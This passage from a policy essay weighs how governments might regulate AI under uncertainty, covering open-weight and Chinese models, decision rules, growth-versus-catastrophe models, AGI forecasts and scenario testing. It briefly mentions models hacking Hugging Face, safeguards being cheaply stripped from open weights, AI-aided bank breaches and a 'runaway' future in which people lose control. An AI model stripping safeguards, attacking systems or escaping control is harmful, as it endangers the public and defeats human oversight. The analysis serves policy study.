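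Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Governments would then have time to respond to problems as they appear. They also think that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands concentrate power while they last, and that one leak or one rival developer can undo them.

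Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to a customer or to a fraud victim. They conclude that the best defenses against phishing are email filters and browser warnings, which work regardless of who wrote the message. By the same logic, a government should help software companies use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and should screen DNA orders instead of relying on every chatbot to refuse every dangerous question. These measures would be worth having even if restrictions on models also worked.

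One problem with this argument is that slow adoption affects defenders more than attackers. A hospital needs a budget, staff training and perhaps a regulator's approval before it replaces its old software, while a criminal can download a model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders have the same tools and can use them first, as software companies do when they search their code for bugs before release. That works well for a company that updates its product automatically, but much less well for a hospital that can't replace its software quickly.

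### China's models in American companies

American policy on open-weight models has been permissive under both parties. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. In 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release more of them. Chinese companies have taken the lead in open-weight models anyway, and some American businesses use their models.

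A seven-month study by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China finds that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so trade and spending figures can't show how common such use is.

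The chairmen see a deliberate strategy behind the low prices. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Chinese developers are losing a lot of money on their models, and state funds and subsidized compute help support them. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and models under such licenses would probably lose the EU's open-source exemption.

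The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run a Chinese model on American servers, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. Replacing a model can still be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one it had built into a larger system. A model might also have hidden flaws or political biases that ordinary tests miss, and its origin is hard to trace once companies have adapted and renamed it.

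The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, tracking more closely where companies use them, and developing competitive American open-weight models. Industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had already called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. The experts have an obvious interest in this view, but the committees' own evidence on prices supports the warning about costs. American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China, but attackers could download them just as easily.

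### The case against publishing weights

Developers can't fix or recall weights that people have already downloaded, which also limits what regulators can do. In September, a European Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could stop the developer and European websites from distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies would still work.

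Safeguards don't last either. The House committees estimate that someone can strip them from a powerful open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of compute. In September an American AI company reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American company competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

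Holding back Mythos therefore gave defenders about five months before others could download a similar model. That is useful to a software company with a good security team, but DoorDash would need longer to replace a single model.

Disclosure can't prevent a release like Zhipu's. A company can publish a careful safety plan, report truthfully that its model is dangerous, and still release the model if the plan allows it. SB 53 lets each company choose the level of danger at which it will act. Its heaviest duties also apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year, and a developer that gives its models away may never earn that much. If that developer is in China, California would struggle to collect a penalty.

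Attackers already use open models. According to public reports that the House committees cite, one attacker used a DeepSeek model and an open-source hacking tool from China to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the banks needed better defenses. But banks already spend heavily on security and have regulators who check it. If they can't keep up, small hospitals and water companies probably won't either.

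### What open regulation bets on

A government that relies on open regulation is betting that AI's harms will arrive gradually and leave time to recover. Disclosure and lawsuits help people learn from mistakes, so the early mistakes have to be small enough to survive. The strategy makes sense if takeoff is slow and defenders adopt AI almost as quickly as attackers do. It also makes sense if powerful models will spread no matter what one country does, because restrictions at home would then mostly disadvantage domestic developers.

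Open regulation looks like a much worse bet if takeoff is fast. SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally, but large developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from that use every three months. If AI research sped up enough to fit a year of progress into one month, the summary could arrive after the decisions it should have informed.

Several findings would count against open regulation. One would be that attackers using open models regularly succeed against organizations with good, up-to-date security, where resilience should work best. Another would be controlled tests showing that an open-weight model gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. This would be more serious than the cyber evidence, because a software company can patch a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes months and a single release of a pathogen could kill many people.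 A third would be that companies often break their published plans and that penalties don't change this.

Evidence for openness would include fewer successful attacks as defenders adopt AI, and incident reports that lead other companies to fix the same fault. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence, because open-weight models with cyber abilities close to those of Mythos Preview have been available only since about September.

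## Comparing policies when probabilities are disputed

Investment, restriction and open regulation each suit a different AI trajectory, and nobody can yet say which trajectory AI will follow. A government still has to choose, so it needs a rule for comparing policies that do well in one future and badly in another. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which can lead to different choices from the same facts.

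Suppose a panel of advisers scores four policies from 0 (a disaster) to 100 (about as good as anyone could hope for) on three trajectories. In the first, AI progresses slowly. In the second, it progresses fast, but people can manage it. In the third, the runaway trajectory, it progresses so fast that people lose control of the most capable systems. One of the four policies, the mixed policy, combines compulsory testing with some public investment and some limits on compute. The scores are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

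| Policy | Slow | Fast but manageable | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Restriction | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Open regulation | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Mixed policy | 75 | 80 | 45 |

Each of the three pure strategies is best in one column. The mixed policy is best in none.

### Four decision rules

Write u(a, s) for the score of policy *a* on trajectory *s*, and p(s) for the probability of that trajectory. The expected value of a policy is its average score, weighted by probability:

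EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over the trajectories.

The rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. Let *p* be the probability of the runaway trajectory, and split the rest evenly between the other two. The expected values are then:

- investment: 85 − 75p
- restriction: 57.5 + 2.5p
- open regulation: 77.5 − 52.5p
- mixed policy: 77.5 − 32.5p

Investment scores highest if *p* is below about 0.18, the mix does from there to about 0.57, and restriction does above that. Open regulation never scores highest under an even split, but it does if slow progress is very likely. For example, with a 0.9 chance of slow progress and a 0.1 chance of fast but manageable progress, it scores 83.5 and investment scores 81.

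Maximin ignores probabilities and looks only at each policy's worst score:

choose the *a* with the largest min u(a, s), taking the minimum over trajectories.

The worst scores are 10 for investment, 50 for restriction, 25 for open regulation and 45 for the mix, so maximin selects restriction.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves on a trajectory and what the best available policy would have achieved there:

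R(a, s) = max u(b, s) − u(a, s), taking the maximum over all policies *b* on the menu.

The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Slow | Fast but manageable | Runaway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Restriction | 35 | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| Open regulation | 0 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Mixed policy | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The mix wins easily, because it is never far behind the best policy.

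Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means accepting any option that is good enough. Here a policy passes if

u(a, s) ≥ T on every trajectory,

where *T* is a threshold set in advance. With a threshold of 40, restriction and the mix both pass, and the rule doesn't choose between them. At 50 only restriction passes, and at 60 nothing does. The threshold can also vary. Legislators might insist on 70 if AI stays manageable but settle for 40 if it doesn't, and then only the mix passes.

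So investment, restriction, open regulation and the mix can all come out on top, and the advisers haven't changed a single score.

### Maximin and precaution

Maximin appeals to people who worry about catastrophe, but it compares policies only by their lowest scores. It selects restriction because restriction scores five points higher than the mix in the worst case, even though it scores 25 points lower if progress is slow. If the panel raised the mix's runaway score from 45 to 51, maximin would select the mix instead.

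In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, a regulator following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, would ban it. An earlier article, *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

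He takes the cases more favorable to maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when three conditions hold together: the chooser can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second.

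AI may meet the first and third conditions, but the second, that we care little about the gains we give up, is hard to defend. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. Restriction in the table gives up 35 points on the slow trajectory, which is a large loss.

Economists often object that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow maximin, since it could require giving up a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because it assumes that the chooser knows the disaster's probability. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a government would lose by avoiding it. A government can answer both questions, at least roughly, without probabilities.

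A strict precautionary principle requires regulation of anything that might be harmful, even without proof that harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that this forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Restricting AI, for example, could delay a cure for a disease or leave a hospital with software that attackers can break into. Anyone who invokes precaution against AI therefore has to explain why these dangers count for less than the dangers of AI.

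### The flaw in minimax regret

Minimax regret avoids maximin's extreme caution, but its ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is available. If only investment and open regulation are available, the best runaway score becomes 25, so investment's largest regret is 15 (25 − 10). Open regulation's largest regret is 20, from the fast trajectory, so minimax regret favors investment.

Adding restriction raises the best runaway score to 60, which raises investment's largest regret to 50 and open regulation's to 35. Open regulation now ranks ahead of investment, though neither policy has changed. Open regulation ties with restriction at 35, but if restriction scored 45 on the slow trajectory instead of 50, restriction's largest regret would be 40. Open regulation would then win outright, and adding restriction would have reversed the order of the other two policies without being chosen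 itself.

This is defensible, because a government that ended in disaster has more to regret if it passed up restriction when that option was really available. But minimax regret is easy to abuse in politics. A lobbyist who wants open regulation to beat investment could get a senator to propose restriction, with no intention of passing it. Anyone who uses minimax regret should first settle the list of options, leave out proposals that could never become law, and check whether removing any one option changes the winner.

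Expected value doesn't have this flaw. With fixed probabilities, each policy's average depends only on its own scores.

### Must you always have a probability?

Bayesians hold that a rational person can always assign probabilities, even to unique events, because a probability measures how strongly someone believes something. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this view its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), three years after proposing minimax regret. He listed conditions that he thought rational choices should satisfy. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, someone who would prefer A to B if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer A when they don't know. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they were maximizing expected value with a single set of probabilities.

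There is also a practical argument for stating probabilities. Under the even split, a government that prefers the mix to investment is acting as if the runaway trajectory had a probability of at least 18 percent. If officials will act on a number anyway, they may as well state it so that others can challenge it.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many people make and that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Asked whether they would rather win $100 for drawing red or for drawing black, many people choose red. Asked whether they would rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow".

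The first choice implies that black has a probability below 1/3. In the second, black or yellow has a probability of exactly 2/3, so preferring it implies that red or yellow has a probability below 2/3. Yellow must then be below 1/3 and black above 1/3, which contradicts the first choice. People seem to prefer known odds, and Ellsberg thought this could be reasonable. A Bayesian can reply that this preference is one of many common mistakes people make with probabilities.

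Sunstein sides with the critics. He accepts that an observer can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, but notes that the same is true of his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, and nobody would consider those probabilities well founded. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who noted that a political scientist could name the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but no one would consider acting on them.

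Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, apply this criticism to forecasts of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability must be based on either a record of similar events, such as the one a car insurer has, or a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Forecasts of extinction by AI have neither basis, so they are guesses, and they vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more.

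Forecasters' track records can't settle whose probabilities to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections could therefore still give a 1 percent probability to an event whose true probability is one in a million.

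They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about whether restriction would raise or lower it. Their skepticism is also no reason to treat the risk as zero.

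### Deciding with a range

The two camps may not need to settle this before they choose a policy. A legislator who puts the probability of the runaway trajectory at 25 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can both vote for the mix, because it has the highest expected value at any probability from 18 to 57 percent. They only need to agree that the probability is in that range. Sunstein recommends a similar breakeven analysis when the range of outcomes is known. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even at the low end.

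Another approach is to keep a set of probabilities and judge each policy by its lowest expected value across the set. Suppose the panel agrees only that the runaway trajectory has a probability between 5 and 40 percent, with the rest split evenly. The lowest expected values are 55 for investment, 57.6 for restriction, 56.5 for open regulation and 64.5 for the mix. The mix ranks first as long as the top of the range is between 18 and about 61 percent. If the top is below 18 percent, investment ranks first.

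This suits a divided panel, but it gives the most pessimistic member a lot of power. Raising the lowest estimate from 5 to 10 percent would hardly affect the result, while raising the highest could change the policy. The panel needs some standard for admitting an estimate, such as requiring the person who made it to explain the evidence for it.

### The table comes before the rule

All of these methods start from a finished table. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher Casey Helgeson says he thinks decision theorists pay too little attention to how people make this table. Even the rules designed for deeper uncertainty, Helgeson observes, assume that somebody has already listed the policies, divided up the possible futures and worked out the consequences. Researchers who advise on water supplies and climate adaptation put much more of their effort into those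 steps, and often don't use an explicit decision rule.

People who have no idea of the odds sometimes treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. In the invented table, if each of the three trajectories has a probability of one third, the mix wins with an average of 66.7. But suppose an adviser splits the runaway trajectory into three, according to whether people lose control through an accident, a theft or a military race, and gives each the same scores as before. Each of the five trajectories now has a probability of one fifth, and restriction wins by 59 to 58. The winner changed because the adviser described one column in more detail, even though nobody learned anything about AI.

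The choice of which policies to list in the rows matters just as much. If the panel had scored only the three pure strategies, restriction and open regulation would have tied under minimax regret, and it would not have considered the mix.

Broad columns require experts to estimate fewer probabilities, but Helgeson notes that each column then combines very different outcomes. A runaway trajectory might mean a month of failed payment systems or the end of humanity, and a score of 10 can't describe both. How analysts choose scenarios therefore affects the answer at least as much as the rule they apply afterwards.

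### When the worst case is extinction

If investment could lead to extinction on the runaway trajectory, many people would say that a score of 10 is far too high. If the panel changes that score to −10,000 and leaves every other score alone, investment's expected value becomes 85 − 10,085*p*. The mix then overtakes investment once *p* passes 0.075 percent, or about one in 1,340, so a probability that most people would ignore in daily life would decide national policy.

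The tournament medians show when the dispute over probabilities matters. For illustration, suppose the runaway trajectory under investment means extinction. With the original score of 10, the cutoff is 18 percent, so the AI experts' 3 percent and the forecasters' 0.38 percent both favor investment. With a score of −10,000, both favor the mix. With −500, the cutoff is about 1.4 percent, so the AI experts' figure favors the mix and the forecasters' favors investment. Experts who disagree about the odds should therefore first check whether their estimates lie on opposite sides of a cutoff.

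The size of the loss assigned to extinction depends on values. Someone who counts only people alive today will assign a much smaller loss than someone who also counts everyone who might be born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the second position to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is large enough, preventing extinction takes priority over everything else, however unlikely extinction is.

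Even for people who accept the values, a tiny probability can count against a policy as well as for it. Green-Lowe's strict rules, for example, might raise the risk instead of lowering it. The choice then depends on which of two very small probabilities is larger, and nobody knows. The argument from extinction is much stronger when the probabilities are a few percent and there is a specific reason to think a policy would lower them.

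Climate economists faced a milder version of this problem. Their early models included gradual warming but left out abrupt, irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes research that added five such changes, which can trigger one another. Including them raised the estimated cost to society of emitting carbon nearly eightfold.

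### Economists' models of growth against catastrophe

Economists have built models that weigh AI's benefits against the risk of catastrophe. These models still need probabilities, but they show how much the answer depends on their other inputs.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI would raise consumption by 10 percent a year but carry a 1 percent risk of human extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

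v(c) ≤ g / δ,

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6. With these assumptions g/δ is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

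When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Then v(c) rises by 4 when consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction over that period. Economists more often assume that well-being levels off as people get richer. In one standard version, v(c) = 7c − 1, with today's consumption set at 1, so v(c) reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and society should not start under either assumption.

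Jones also asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because extra wealth matters less as people get richer. But if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people could accept a risk of more than one in four, since they would be trading one chance of dying against another. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the trade-off.

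In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what a country should pay to make AI safer, leaving aside whether to develop it. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. His baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years and that spending could eliminate half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP. In most of the cases he tried, it is at least 1 percent of GDP a year.

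This result holds without relying on tiny probabilities or on future generations, whom the baseline leaves out, but it depends on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and no data exist to check that. If the risk is low and the spending ineffective, the best amount to spend can be zero. He also cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that it may be better to speed up growth to get through the dangerous period sooner.

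*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's model, some industries can't go back to the old technology after a disaster strikes. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. In the paper's example, the probability starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 8 percent. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

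They also find that a more powerful technology can call for slower adoption. If AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it raises growth to 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60. A more capable technology can do more damage, and a few years' delay is a small loss relative to such large long-run gains. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. It also depends on people learning about the danger simply by waiting. If they learn mainly by using AI, adopting it early in a few industries could be worth the risk.

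Companies in this model adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use, or keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low. Using a different model, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That kind of liability wouldn't help against extinction, because no one would be alive to enforce it.

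Worst-case reasoning can also be more selective than maximin. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that the regulator has a probability that a technology is harmful, but doesn't know what the company has privately learned about it or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. They apply the worst case only to those two unknowns. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by capping how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

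*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to satisficing. In its scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1 percent, and to delay AI by no more than 12 months so that a rival can't take the lead. The main unknown is how much protection safety research can produce. Without that research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If research is as productive as Gan estimates, reducing the danger to the ceiling takes about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the maximum delay it can last 30. The regulator therefore can't keep both promises unless research is at least 17/30, or 57 percent, as productive as estimated.

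The policy Gan studies most closely puts safety research first and then repeats the original development schedule, using the extra chips that become available in the meantime. It works only if research is somewhat more productive than that minimum. At the lowest productivity where it works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the productivity estimate to the same group's judgments. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so a regulator that made both promises today would not know whether it could keep them.

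## Building scenarios and stress-testing a policy

Before a regulator can test a promise about AI risk, someone has to choose which futures to test it against. Forecasts can help with that choice, even if nobody trusts them enough to assign them probabilities.

### What forecasts can supply

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters survey experts, collect predictions on public websites and betting markets, estimate when developers will have as much compute as a human brain, or extend past trends in test scores.

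All of these methods now give earlier dates than they used to. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than most.

A date that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a plan. The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for when machines would fully automate all labor was 2116, 69 years later than that date. Employers would need time to install the machines but are unlikely to need 69 years, so part of the gap probably comes from how people read the two questions. Experts also have a poor record of making such forecasts. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, the experts' forecasts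 were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals by how consistent and independent they are, which is different from how well they predict a date:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | More compute doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Company investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
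| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and forecasters are an unusual group |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods or tests could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record |
| Economic effects | Low | No agreement on how AI spreads |

Two of the high ratings look generous. Sarma and colleagues concede that companies may invest mainly for fear of falling behind each other, and that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives. The signals may therefore share errors. Growth in compute is the safest of the six to use, because analysts can count chips and power stations.

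### Three camps of experts

Experts disagree about capability, diffusion and takeoff, and Sarma and colleagues sort them into three camps. "Scaling maximalists", such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, expect that more compute and modest improvements to current methods will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They want governments to invest urgently in safety.

"Paradigm shift advocates" think developers need new ideas first. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that models trained to predict text don't understand the physical world and can't plan. Advocates who expect a few targeted inventions to be enough tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s. Those who think current methods face fundamental limits say the 2050s or later, and would rather governments regulate today's narrower systems.

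"Economic skeptics" may accept that the technology will arrive early, but they expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. They think governments can wait for job losses to appear in the data before responding.

An analyst can test a policy without deciding which camp is right, by taking at least one future from each camp and checking whether the policy would be tolerable in all of them.

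### How the picture changed in 2026

Sarma and colleagues also described the state of AI in five areas in early 2026, and at least three of the descriptions are out of date. They placed the best models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, but in September Epoch AI declared the set's hardest tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. They also wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex security operations alone, but in July OpenAI's test models hacked Hugging Face.

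The third area is AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The results are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes newer OpenAI figures in which agents working without help finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). METR found a similar split when it updated its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom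 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

AI has improved faster than forecasters expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours, up from five. The measurement was very rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

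The best-known scenario has a similar history. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might take over AI research during 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI to about 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to about 75 percent, which would put those events between roughly August 2027 and December 2028.

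Their forecasts had started moving earlier again by then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

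In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather give up its human researchers than give up AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

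The dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. For planning, it matters more that the group's own model, less than three months earlier, had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's work. A government that had planned only for the likely futures in that model would have left out the one the group now believes in.

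Forecasts of AI progress may be wrong. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters extrapolate from test scores to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Naam found that their estimates were 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. He had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Short task lengths also don't rule out fast progress, because a researcher can run many agents at once. A careful planner would keep both a scenario in which AI research has already doubled in speed and one in which agents need constant human help for years.

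### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making is a method for testing a policy against many futures without first agreeing on their odds. RAND researchers developed it, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how it works. It can be broken into five steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options and what they are uncertain about. Analysts build a computer model that connects these, and everyone agrees on what counts as failure.
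2. The analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the failures for conditions that they have in common.
4. Everyone looks for changes to the policy that would help under those conditions, and the analysts run the revised versions.
5. The analysts show what each version costs and which failures remain, so that the decision-makers can choose or go round again.

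Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a policy, rather than a forecast as in "predict-then-act", and identify the conditions under which it would fail. People can often agree on those conditions even if they disagree about how likely they are.

### A water plan tested against 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on pumping 75 percent more groundwater and using 600 percent more recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan.

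The model covered the years to 2030 and varied the climate, the agency's success in carrying out its plan, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology. The agency counted a future as a failure if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures. Nobody knew how likely each future was, so this doesn't mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing.

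Three of the six uncertain factors combined to cause the high costs. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 percent, the share of rain that soaks into the ground had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to reduce imports more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would probably still work.

RAND then tried revisions. If the agency began with the same actions but checked its supplies every five years and adjusted, failures fell to about 30. Adopting every proposed improvement at once removed almost all the failures, but was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose a middle course. It would keep checking its supplies, recycle more water early and store more from wet years. This plan failed in 25 futures.

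Lempert and colleagues report that the process won support even from customers who doubted climate change. They helped develop the method, so they aren't neutral judges of it. The drop from 120 to 25 comes from a computer model, so it doesn't measure how much money the agency later saved.

### Testing a chip export control

A spreadsheet model is enough to try the same steps on a limit on chip sales to China. Suppose the American government wants Chinese developers to stay at least six months behind, so that companies can use the newest AI to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have equally good models. The policy fails if the lead is shorter than six months.

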